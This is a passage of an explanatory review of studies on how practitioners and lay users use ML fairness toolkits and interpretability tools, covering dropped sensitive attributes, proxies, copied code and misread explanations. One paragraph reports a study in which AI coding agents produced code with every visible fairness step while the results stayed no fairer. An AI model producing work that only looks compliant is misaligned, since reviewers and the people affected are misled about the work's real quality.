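In a 2022 study, Deng and colleagues asked practitioners to build a model that would help teachers decide which students should get extra tutoring. The data covered about 650 students in Portuguese secondary schools, including their grades, sex, address, and parents' education and jobs. The researchers chose this data set because several of its features might count as sensitive, and because practitioners were less likely to know it than the data in popular fairness examples.

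Participants first spent 30 to 60 minutes alone exploring the data, deciding what their model should predict, and training it. In a 60-minute interview, they then explained their choices, explored the two toolkits for about half an hour, and picked one to measure and reduce unfairness in their model. This was a think-aloud study, so participants said what they were thinking as they worked.

The researchers looked for practitioners who had encountered fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Forty-one responded, and the 11 who finished the study had an average of three years' experience in machine learning. Because they were willing to spend two hours on it for a $50 gift card, they were probably more interested in fairness than most of their colleagues, so indifference is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

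### Dropping the sensitive attribute

Nine of the 11 participants considered sex a sensitive attribute, usually as an obvious starting point. "The first thing is, of course, check the sex," one said. Participants also drew on their own experience. A former teacher worried about the columns for parents' jobs, because teachers may judge children differently if their parents are well educated.

Seven participants then tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex or address. One said, "To make the model fair, I'd rather just remove it before training." None of the seven considered whether a seemingly neutral feature might be a proxy that carries much of the same information as the one they had dropped.

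Suppose a school has 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 of each need tutoring. Teachers recommended 60 of the boys for it but only 20 of the girls. A practitioner trains a model on those recommendations and deletes the sex column, but keeps one recording who plays football. Playing football is unrelated to needing tutoring or, among students of the same sex, to being recommended for it. But 80 of the boys play, while only 20 of the girls do.

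| | Boys recommended | Girls recommended | All recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays football | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52 of 100 |
| Does not play | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 28 of 100 |

The model learns that teachers recommended 52% of the football players and 28% of everyone else. If it selects each student whose estimated chance of being recommended is above 50%, it selects all the football players, who are 80 boys and 20 girls. It therefore picks four boys for every girl, compared with the teachers' three, even though it has no record of the students' sex.

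Deleting the column from the data also makes the disparity harder to find because, according to Fairlearn's FAQ, it is hard to assess a model's effect on different groups without knowing who belongs to them. A practitioner can avoid this by withholding the column from the model but keeping it to compare the groups afterwards.

Removing a sensitive attribute can make the outcome worse for the group it was meant to protect. In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan generated artificial hiring data in which about a third of the applicants were women, and suitable women tended to have less experience than suitable men. When the model used both experience and gender, women made up 27% of the people it selected. Without gender, the model could no longer correct for the difference in experience, so women's share fell to 17% and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. They built the data to make this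 point, and they note that removing the attribute may help in other data.

In real school records, other columns also carry information about sex. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) describes analyzing a related file on 395 mathematics students with an algorithm that infers causal links from statistical patterns. The algorithm identified study time, going out, and weekday and weekend drinking as dependent on sex. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) reports a more direct test on the same collection of data. Its models predicted final grades without the sex column, but every model's average prediction for Portuguese grades still differed significantly between boys and girls. The difference isn't necessarily unfair, since accurate predictions will differ if one sex gets better grades, but a practitioner would have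 to compare the groups to find it.

Practitioners can have good reasons to leave out a sensitive attribute. Lenders typically do so to avoid treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026). They also compare outcomes between groups and look for proxies, though often through a mix of judgment and improvised tests. Some participants in the tutoring study worked in finance and may have brought this habit with them, but unlike the lenders, none of the seven participants looked for proxies.

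Some researchers consider keeping the sensitive attribute to be the mistake. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, had ten language models write machine-learning code for tasks such as credit scoring. On average, each sensitive attribute was an input in about 88% of the programs. The language models mostly left out irrelevant columns such as favorite color, so they were not just using every available column. Bui and colleagues call excluding sensitive attributes a basic principle of fairness. By their measure, the seven practitioners who dropped sex would have scored well, as would the football example. But a list of inputs is a poor test of either fairness or unfairness, because the disparity is in the predictions.

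Deng and colleagues observed participants making this mistake while preparing their data and models, before they explored Fairlearn or AIF360, so the toolkits did not cause it. Fairlearn's FAQ has an entry titled "Why not just ignore the sensitive features?", but someone who thinks removing the column was enough has little reason to look for it.

### Changing the problem to suit the software

Seven participants had originally framed the task as regression, predicting a student's grade as a number. Five of them switched to classification, which sorts students into categories such as "needs tutoring" and "does not," after discovering that both toolkits supported it better. One replaced a linear regression with the decision-tree classifier from Fairlearn's example notebook to make the notebook easier to follow. Another said they would have chosen classification from the start if they had known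 about the difference in support. Only two of the 11 participants raised concerns about letting the software determine this choice.

Classification is a legitimate way to model this data. The researchers who introduced the data set used both classification and regression, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Student Performance* (2014) page. But classification requires a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can change which group appears disadvantaged. Suppose a model predicts grades of 5, 7, 11 and 13 for four boys and 8, 9, 9 and 12 for four girls, on the Portuguese scale of 0 to 20. If everyone below 10 gets tutoring, two boys and three girls get it, but if the cutoff is 8, two boys and no girls do.

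The cutoff also determines how many students each error rate is calculated from. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022), which examines how the grade threshold affects fairness metrics, lists a class ratio of 5.49 to 1 for its 649 students, or about 549 in one class and 100 in the other. If a practitioner sets aside a quarter of the data for testing, the test set will include only about 25 students from the smaller class. If those students are split evenly by sex, each group has 12 or 13, so one extra mistake changes a group's error rate by about eight percentage points. A gap of that size would look serious on a fairness report but could easily be due to chance.

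A practitioner repeating the exercise today would have less reason to switch. Fairlearn's metrics can now evaluate any regression model, and two of its mitigation methods support regression through bounded group loss, a constraint that limits the average error in every group.

### Copied example code

While exploring the data, participants recognized the limits of their knowledge. Four wanted to show their analysis to domain experts, and one of them would have consulted education and legal experts before doing any modeling. Another participant wanted to ask the people who built the data set how they had defined the features. But most participants later copied their fairness code directly from tutorials or documentation.

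Only one participant, a data scientist at a retailer who had studied sociology, tried to reason through what a particular metric or sensitive attribute would mean for the students. Even this participant was among the seven who dealt with unfairness by dropping features.

Copying an example is a normal way to learn a new library, but copied fairness code can contain a decision about who should get what. Suppose 32 of 100 boys and 12 of 100 girls are failing, and the school has 44 tutoring places, exactly enough for them all. A practitioner copies an example that enforces demographic parity, or equal selection rates. Each group gets 22 places, so ten failing boys go without tutoring and ten girls who are passing receive it. The code runs without an error, and the measured gap in selection rates is zero.

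Copied code can also carry over the wrong definition of a positive result. In a hiring example, a positive prediction usually means that the applicant gets the job. If the school's data uses 1 for "passed," the true-positive rate is the share of passing students whom the model correctly predicts will pass. The tutoring is for failing students, but equalizing that rate between boys and girls does not directly help those whom the model wrongly predicts will pass.

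The study's schedule may have encouraged copying, since participants had only about 20 minutes to write code with a toolkit they had just encountered. When asked about this, participants suggested they would work the same way in their jobs. "There is always a time constraint in the real work," one said. The experiment couldn't test that. Nobody did the task without a toolkit, so it also can't show whether the toolkits made people's choices better or worse.

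Practitioners can now have an AI agent write the code instead of copying a tutorial. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested two agents, AIDE and MLZero, on classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign. When the instructions added only "Be fair towards skin tone," none of AIDE's seven programs used the skin-tone column or measured fairness. When the instructions suggested particular methods, all seven programs measured fairness and tried to improve it, often by changing the weight given to each skin tone. The results were still no fairer, because the models were often close to guessing on the darkest skin. The agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones may do much better, but the study shows that code can include every fairness step a reviewer might look for without making the results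 fairer.

### What participants wanted from a toolkit

Eight of the 11 participants noticed that Fairlearn resembled scikit-learn, the Python library they already used to build models, and thought this would help them fit it into their work. Six found Fairlearn's dashboard useful. One had felt uncomfortable with a toolkit that "was doing something to the data" out of sight, and was more at ease after seeing the dashboard's charts. Others thought the charts would help them persuade managers. The dashboard has since moved to a separate Microsoft project, and Fairlearn now offers simpler plots.

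Deng and colleagues added an anonymous online survey to find out whether such experiences were common. Of the 71 people who started it, 56 completed at least one section and 21 completed all of it. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

| Question | People counted | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Why would you explore a fairness toolkit? | 39 | 32 to learn concepts and terms; 27 to learn the usual process |
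| Does your organization have a defined process for fairness? | 31 | 5 yes; 15 no; 11 not sure |
| Which experts would you involve? | 27 | 21 legal and regulatory; 20 business domain; 14 reputational risk |
| Does stakeholder demand affect whether you test for fairness? | 24 | 22 said it was important |
| Would you look for the fastest available solution? | 24 | 14 agreed |
| Would you get enough time and resources to address a concern? | 21 | 11 yes; 10 no |
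| Why not use a toolkit as it comes? (people who would rather build or extend their own) | 19 | 14 needed to understand the low-level implementation |

The first row helps explain the copying, because people who open a toolkit to learn what fairness metrics are can't yet judge whether an example's metric suits their problem. Many of them may also be in a hurry, given the 14 people who would look for the fastest solution.

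The researchers advertised the survey partly in online machine-learning and fairness communities, so the respondents were probably more engaged with the subject than practitioners in general. Even so, only five of 31 knew of a defined process at work. The answers about time and resources are less reliable because those questions came near the end, after most respondents had left. The researchers suspect that questions about workplace culture discouraged some people.

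### Comparing practitioners with and without a toolkit

For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners between April and June 2022 to see what toolkits change. Eleven had experience with Fairlearn, nine had experience with AIF360, and ten had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness.

The ten newcomers did two tasks, with a tutorial on one of the toolkits in between. In the first, a hospital wanted to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. In the second, an insurer wanted to predict who would make heavy use of medical services. The researchers compared what each newcomer did before and after the tutorial. The 20 experienced users did only the hospital task, with their own toolkit available, and the researchers compared them with the newcomers who had not yet seen a toolkit.

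The researchers altered both data sets so that careless work could cause harm. In the hospital data, they made a patient's region correlate closely with race, so that deleting race would leave a proxy behind. In the insurer's data, most of the missing weights belonged to women, so deleting incomplete records would remove many women. Participants could describe their steps instead of coding them, and the interviewers supplied ready-made code for particular analyses on request.

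Neither comparison isolates the effect of the software. The tutorial explained algorithmic fairness as well as the toolkit, and no group did both tasks without the tutorial, so a lecture with no software might have produced the same change. The experienced users had chosen to learn a toolkit and may have already thought carefully about fairness before using one. The researchers also recruited partly through the toolkits' own Discord and Slack channels.

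### More attention to fairness, and more box-ticking

During the hospital task, the newcomers did not readily think about fairness. After the tutorial, they discussed how their model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and considered ways to reduce a disparity. One realized that bias could enter at any stage, not only through the data. Another could imagine running a quick check and finding a problem they hadn't thought of. The experienced users mostly valued the toolkits for saving time and giving them a way to discuss fairness with colleagues who don't code.

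But many participants computed every available metric without considering whether it suited the problem, then declared the model satisfactory if the numbers reached some value, often an arbitrary one. Six of the ten newcomers did this, as did four of the nine participants with some fairness experience and two of the 11 with the most. The trend is plausible, but the groups are small. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the newcomers and the most experienced group would occur about 8% of the time.

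It's hard to say whether the toolkits caused practitioners to treat fairness as a box to tick. Some superficial use was bound to appear once people who had never measured fairness had a tool for it. A superficial check may still be better than none if it reveals a large gap that someone investigates, but it does harm when people stop discussing fairness because the score is good. One participant complained that "fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox," and 55% of the more experienced participants voiced concerns about the toolkits.

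The participants gave less thought to what the metrics leave out. When the interviewers asked whether a metric such as demographic parity was enough, four said a different metric would capture what the first one missed. The tasks raised problems that no metric in either toolkit covers, such as whether an insurer should set prices by predicting who will need care, or what a wrong prediction would mean for a patient's family. Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits made people think about such harms either more or less.

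Some participants thought they had learned more from the interview than from the toolkit. When asked whether seeing the toolkit had changed their view of harms, one newcomer said the change came more from the whole discussion and credited the interviewer's questions. Another began to think about proxies after the interviewer mentioned them, and realized that "just protecting some variables" did not remove the bias. None of the seven participants in the tutoring study had realized this unprompted. *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) reports a similar effect among computer science undergraduates, whose views shifted after a lecture and discussion that covered the weakness of ignoring sensitive features. Well-timed questions may therefore do some of what people hope toolkits will do, and toolkit designers have proposed building them in as warnings or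 checklists.

### Personal and organizational factors

Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference between Fairlearn users and AIF360 users in how they thought about harm. Participants gave the same reasons, such as compatibility with their existing code, for preferring different toolkits. The differences between individuals were much larger, and the researchers looked for explanations in participants' backgrounds and workplaces.

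How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than how long they had worked on it. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly through code, and 70% of the newcomers, looked at all the metrics without considering what they meant. But all ten people who had discussed fairness with researchers or multidisciplinary teams chose metrics to fit the case. One participant whose training had used case studies identified several harms, while four whose ethics courses had introduced toolkits mentioned none.

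General experience with machine learning helped too. Three people with no fairness training compared the model's performance across groups anyway, because they were used to checking where a model fails. Participants with backgrounds in ethics, industrial design and sociology identified more of the relevant harms, which fits with the sociology graduate in the tutoring study. Some people said their nationality, culture or gender had shaped what they noticed, and one felt obliged to act because they belonged to several disadvantaged groups.

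Some newcomers understood "bias" only as a statistical distortion, such as a blood-pressure monitor that reads too high. A toolkit could easily reinforce this confusion, because they could follow a tutorial on "bias mitigation" and think it was about faulty instruments.

Participants said that in their jobs, usually nobody asked for a fair model. Clients and managers specified accuracy, cost or speed, and often made the final decision on deployment even when a practitioner reported a problem. Few participants knew who was responsible for fairness in their organization. Some thought it was the developer's job, because managers can't read the code, and others thought it belonged to managers or an ethics committee. Several volunteered to work on fairness in addition to their normal duties.

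An organization can also discourage the use of a method that works. One participant worried about mitigation methods that change a model's outputs after training. This person thought a company that admitted to using one would appear to be adding bias on purpose, whatever the effect on the measured gap. Improving the toolkit's code or documentation would not remove that objection.

These findings can guide further research, but they don't establish causes. The 30 participants differed in training, experience, job and background, so the researchers could not separate the effects of these factors, and they call for larger quantitative studies. The workplace findings also rest on what participants said about their jobs. During the interviews, participants had no manager or colleagues to consult, and the hospital and insurer were fictional, so the researchers could not observe what practitioners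 do when a fairness problem threatens a deadline.

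## Controlled experiments on what people understand from the tools

Unlike the observational studies, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur and colleagues, 2024) included a comparison group without a tool. In its experiment with 119 practitioners, those who received ready-made explanations spent about a fifth as long answering questions about a model as those who didn't, and got fewer answers right.

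### Ready-made explanations and the do-it-yourself alternative

The researchers recruited through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists, and accepted anyone who rated their machine-learning experience at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 7. Participants had practiced machine learning for a little over three years on average, and data scientists were the largest group. Each person got an online notebook with a model trained on the census income data. As in the 2020 study, the data included false ages of 38 and two columns for education.

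Two of the five groups had static plots, either of a GAM or of SHAP values for a tree-based model. Two had interactive dashboards, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, in which users can edit a person's details and watch the prediction change. The control group had an ordinary tree-based model and no ready-made plots. Its notebook included code for ranking the features and calculating each one's effect as raw numbers, and a link to a package that explains single predictions, so participants could still produce explanations themselves.

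Every participant answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature they would remove from the model and which change would move a particular person into the high-income group. Each question had five options in random order, two of them correct. Of the three wrong options, one matched what stood out most in the plot, one matched a common assumption about income, and one matched neither.

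One question showed a plot of the positive and negative contributions to the model's prediction for one person, with the prediction cropped out, and asked what the model had predicted. The correct answers were that it had predicted more than $50,000, for example because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. The visual trap was the answer that it had predicted less than $50,000 because the intercept, the model's starting value, had a long negative bar. The trap based on assumptions gave the same prediction, but the reason was that the person had never married.

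| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| GAM plots | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

The article's headline figure of "17% less accurate" means 17 percentage points, or a little under one correct answer in five. The difference between the control and SHAP groups is large, about one standard deviation.

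All four tool groups scored between 41% and 44%, barely above the 40% that random guessing would average with two correct options out of five. The kinds of answers they chose also resembled guesses, especially among SHAP users. Guessing would produce the most straightforwardly accurate option 20% of the time, one of the three plausible options 60% of the time, and the implausible option 20% of the time. SHAP users' shares were 26%, 55% and 19%. GAM users did somewhat better, choosing the accurate option 33% of the time and the implausible one 10% of the time. The control group did much better, with 55% and 6%.

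Some of the difference in time is to be expected, because tools are meant partly to save time. Control participants had to find functions and write code, so not all of their extra 15 minutes went into careful thought. Kaur and colleagues also acknowledge that they had trouble recording how long people explored before answering.

Parts of the design may have widened the accuracy gap. The tool groups saw the plot of contributions in the question itself, whereas control participants saw it only if they opened the hint, so mainly tool users were exposed to its misleading visual cue. The hints explained how to read the outputs, and the control group used twice as many as the static-plot groups. But dashboard users opened at least as many hints as the control group and did no better than the static-plot groups, so hints can't fully explain the gap.

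### Bounded rationality and rival explanations

Kaur and colleagues explain the results using bounded rationality, an idea associated with the economist Herbert Simon. People have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they rarely compare every option. Instead they "satisfice," or stop searching once they find something good enough. For example, a diner might order the most popular dish without reading the whole menu.

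This usually works well, but a good-enough answer about a model can be wrong. The researchers give the example of a model that predicts who survived the Titanic. Asked how to change a 37-year-old first-class passenger's prediction from survival to death, a practitioner might suggest raising the age to 70, since older passengers were less likely to survive. The prediction would not change, because the passenger was in first class, but someone who settles for the plausible answer would not test it.

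Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people with static plots would spend less time and effort, use fewer hints, choose plausible answers and be less accurate. They report support for all five predictions. People with interactive dashboards were just as quick and inaccurate, and found the work harder, although the researchers had expected the dashboards to hold their attention longer and so produce better answers. One user said the What-If Tool was almost too burdensome to yield any insights. The researchers concluded that dashboard users had also satisficed, out of frustration.

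The theory now covers people who stop because a task seems easy and people who stop because it seems hopeless. It may be true of both groups, but it's hard to say what results would have counted against it. The high share of plausible answers is also weak evidence, because three of the five options were plausible, so random clicking would have produced about as many.

A simpler explanation is that people misread the plots. Someone who doesn't know what a bar represents can answer quickly and wrongly without having decided that the answer is good enough. The experiment offers some support for this. Participants who knew more about what their tool could do were misled by the visual trap less often (a correlation of −0.27), as were people with more hours of practice, although their background explained only about 9% of the variation. Users of the static plots found them easy, but this doesn't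 rule out confusion, because a plot also feels easy to someone who misreads it without noticing.

Low motivation is another possible explanation. Everyone got a $25 gift card regardless of their score, and answering five questions in four minutes suggests some haste. But control participants had the same incentive and could have clicked through just as quickly. The researchers added help to the control task because they feared that people would give up on it. If the least committed people left anyway, the scores of those who remained would overstate how well the full control group would have done. The groups ended up nearly equal in size, which is weak evidence against this.

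An experimenter could separate these explanations by paying people for correct answers or making them wait before answering. Scores should rise if people had been satisficing, but extra time would do little for someone who has misunderstood the axis. Kaur and colleagues did not vary pay, but they cite a maze experiment in which people relied on AI less uncritically when their pay depended on performance. Kaur and colleagues' own data show that practitioners did worse with ready-made explanations in this setup, but not whether the main cause was stopping early or misreading.

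The researchers also suggest that doubt may be useful, because people with more correct answers were less confident (a correlation of −0.25) and less willing to use the model in practice (−0.28). These correlations combine all five groups. The control group was both more accurate and less confident than the others, which could create a negative correlation overall even if confidence and accuracy were unrelated within each group.

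### Explanations that people understand and over-interpret

A person can read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested for this separately. The study recruited 200 lay users in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and 79% of them reported little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms.

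Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Half saw explanations of a decision tree, and half saw explanations of a logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum. For each explanation, participants marked two statements as "true," "false" or "cannot infer." The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

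For example, one explanation was a bar chart ranking the features by overall importance. Participants could use it to judge a statement about which feature was most important, but not a statement that raising BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The bars showed how much the model relied on each feature, but not whether increasing a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct about what it shows | Recognized what it doesn't show |
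|---|---|---|
| Plot of predictions as two features vary | 85% | about 24% |
| Ranking of features by importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as an equation or tree | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimates from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues report. Guessing at random among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time, so for three of the explanations, people did worse than chance at recognizing the limits.

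Some of this may come from the format. People taking a test tend to assume a question has an answer, and participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was correct four times. The statements also suggested conclusions that participants might not have drawn on their own. These rates therefore don't measure how often someone looking at a similar chart at work would draw conclusions it doesn't support.

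Participants who over-interpreted the importance ranking were more confident than those who recognized its limits, and the same was true of the model itself. Confidence did not clearly differ between the two groups for the other two explanations.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. Participants did score lowest on recognizing the limits of the two explanations they understood best, but the study compared only four explanations, each with its own questions. Individual participants who understood more of what the explanations showed were not significantly better or worse at recognizing what the explanations left out. It is safer to conclude that designers who test only whether users can read a chart will miss a large share of the misunderstandings.

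### Felt and measured understanding of a fairness dashboard

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how well people thought they understood a fairness tool with how well they actually understood it. They recruited 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers through Prolific and had them use FairAware, a dashboard for checking an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. All 70 used the same dashboard, so this was not a controlled experiment.

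FairAware shows four fairness metrics and combines them into an overall score, using weights the user can change. Two of the metrics compare groups, as the demographic parity and disparate-impact measures in Fairlearn and AIF360 do. The other two concern individuals. One measures whether similar candidates get the same result, and the other measures whether a candidate's result would change if an attribute such as gender were different. The researchers generated records for 10,000 imaginary candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they could check the participants' answers.

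Before and after using the dashboard, participants took a nine-question test in which most questions required a written answer. Afterwards they rated their own understanding. The correlation between these ratings and the final test scores was only 0.26.

| Compared with | Felt understanding | Measured understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with fairness metrics | 0.51 | 0.20 (not significant) |
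| Familiarity with graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Mental workload | −0.43 | −0.17 (not significant) |

People tended to feel they understood the tool if it looked familiar and didn't overwhelm them. HR employees did no better on the test than job seekers, and they judged their own understanding no more accurately. If practitioners are similar, the most confident member of a team could easily be the wrong person to interpret the metrics.

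The weak correlation may exaggerate the gap. The researchers wrote their own test because no validated one existed, and errors in any test weaken its correlation with other measures. About 72% of the marks involved FairAware's overall score, and only 16% came from direct questions about what the metrics mean. Someone could understand demographic parity well and still lose marks by misunderstanding how the dashboard combines it with other numbers.

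Despite their low test scores, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that the algorithm treated worst on an attribute of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, usually naming an attribute such as gender without saying which gender. Only four named the wrong group. Success was related to time spent on the task but not to measured understanding. This makes sense because the dashboard displayed scores for each group, so a user could find the lowest score without knowing what it measured. Finding the lowest score may be enough to flag a possible problem, but not to decide whether the gap is unfair or which metric should count most.

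The median test score rose from 39.6% to 43.2% after about 17 minutes with the dashboard. Since everyone took the same test twice, practice may account for some or all of the gain.

Verheyden and colleagues made a slip with one of the metrics themselves. Their "impact ratio" is the disparate-impact ratio, so a low value signals discrimination. Yet their later example of a possible misunderstanding is someone who thinks a high ratio means the algorithm is fair "when it actually indicates the opposite," although by their own definition that person is closer to being right.

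### Whether a readable model helps people catch its mistakes

A natural remedy for misleading explanations is to show people the model itself, if it is simple enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across the experiments, 3,800 laypeople recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for short online tasks, estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

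In the main design, all participants who were given a model saw the same apartments and predictions. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its output. The model used either two features or eight. The two-feature version added $350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot and a constant.

The formula valued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $700,000 more than an ordinary apartment of the same size with one bedroom and one bathroom, a flaw that anyone could in principle spot. The researchers included a three-bathroom apartment of this kind at the end of the test to see whether people would correct the model.

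People who saw the simple formula were much better at predicting the model's output, so they had learned something about how it worked. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see a formula stayed closer to the absurd price than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the wider United States, gave the same result. The test statistics imply differences of about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, which are small but the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect.

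The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In a fourth experiment, with 800 participants, people who got no warning again corrected the model less if they saw the formula, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. When a message pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, participants corrected the model more overall, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. For the second of two strange apartments, though, the remaining difference was uncertain (p = 0.10).

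This is consistent with information overload, although the warning pointed out much of what an attentive user would otherwise have to notice. The kind of mistake also matters. Participants had to correct one bad price in a sequence, with the formula on screen and no way to run tests. A practitioner checking a model before release has more time and can deliberately try unusual inputs.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they found the unusual apartments by looking at the model's coefficients, and that this would have been harder with a model they couldn't read. The formula therefore helped specialists find the fault, even though it hindered online workers.

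### Finding faulty models

A harder test of explanations is whether they reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation. For example, an image classifier might recognize huskies by the snow behind them, which works for photos taken in snow but fails for those taken indoors. Heat maps are a common way to look for such shortcuts because they highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction.

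In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people from a university mailing list to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning, but they were not a sample of working practitioners. Participants saw photographs with the model's predicted breed and one of three kinds of heat map, then rated each model's readiness for sale from 1 to 5.

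Participants readily rejected models with scrambled training labels or a reset final layer, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they would have seen without a heat map. A model trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as sand dunes for Newfoundlands and a highway for pugs, was a more revealing case. The test pictures had these backgrounds too, so the model could name the breeds correctly by relying on the background instead of the dog.

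| Heat map | Average rating of the sound model | Average rating of the model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With two of the methods, people rated the faulty model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the sound one. Most also said that the map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected, so they seem to have used the map. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. As Adebayo and colleagues emphasize, people were unsure about the faulty model and did not reject it outright, but a drop of 1.5 points or more is still a useful warning. The study had no group without heat maps, and the odd backgrounds alone may have made people suspicious.

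Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added that control group in a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They had 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rate dog-breed models for deployment. Only some were told what kinds of false cue to look for. Participants saw heat maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, scores for named concepts, or predictions alone.

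Without advance warning, none of the explanations helped participants detect that the models relied on the false cues. With a warning, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible cues such as a tag or stripes. A blurred background remained hard to detect.

How these methods work helps explain the result. A concept score measures how strongly the model responds to a concept the user has to name, such as "hospital tag." A heat map can highlight a tag only in an image that contains one, so someone who checks a few X-rays without tags may see nothing odd, even if the model relies heavily on tags elsewhere. In tests without human participants, Adebayo and colleagues also found that heat maps could highlight a false cue when the model did not depend on it. Practitioners can therefore use these explanations to test a suspicion, but a map that highlights nothing odd is weak evidence that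 the model has no problem.

SHAP did better in an experiment on choosing between two models. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York. One model was trained on New York listings. The other was trained on Los Angeles listings, so it looked good on Los Angeles data but did worse in New York. Each participant chose ten times which model would be more accurate in use. Some saw random bars as a placebo.

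| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 numeric features | Correct choices, eight more features added |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Ridge regression (a linear model's own weights) | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression (a linear model that drops weak features) | 54.1% | 54.3% |

With the longer list of features, SHAP users chose correctly 9.3 percentage points more often than people who saw random bars. With only numeric features, the advantage was 3.1 points. The 9.3-point improvement is worthwhile for novices on a task much like one practitioners face when a model trained in one place may not work in another.

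The random bars contained no information, yet people who saw them did better than chance on the longer list. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants picked the model with the smaller error on the screen, which would have been right in six of the ten examples. They describe the overall benefit of explanations as marginal, partly because people who saw the ridge model's weights scored 13.5 points lower on the same list than people who saw the random bars. The result for SHAP is better than "marginal" suggests, but it depended heavily on the data.

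### How far the results carry over to practitioners

Only the experiment by Kaur and colleagues compared practitioners who had ready-made explanations with practitioners who had none. It provides good evidence that such explanations can make experienced people faster and less accurate. But it measured accuracy with multiple-choice questions about the model, not by whether people found the false ages in the data. None of these experiments has yet shown that the same loss of accuracy would occur with a model people know well and will be held accountable for.

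Lay participants over-interpreted, as did practitioners in the 2020 survey, where about half of the descriptions of the score were wrong. Technical training evidently doesn't prevent the mistake. It probably makes some versions of it rarer, so the rates that Xuan and colleagues found among people with little knowledge of machine learning shouldn't be applied to data scientists.

The evidence on confidence is less consistent. In the 2020 survey, practitioners who felt they understood the plots tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49, nearly twice the figure for FairAware. One difference is that the survey asked about reading particular plots, while the FairAware test covered a whole dashboard that was new to participants. Practitioners may judge fairly well whether they can read an axis but misjudge whether they understand what the number means for a decision.

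The finding that a visible formula makes errors harder to catch was tested only on laypeople, and it seems the least likely of the findings to hold for practitioners examining a model. It may still apply to their customers. A practitioner who finds a formula helpful during testing could reasonably include it in the finished product, but a loan officer or estate agent deciding one case may be better served by a warning that the case is unusual.

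## Interviews and surveys on interpretability work in companies

Experiments give every participant the same model and questions, so researchers have mostly relied on interviews and surveys to learn what practitioners use interpretability tools for in their own jobs.

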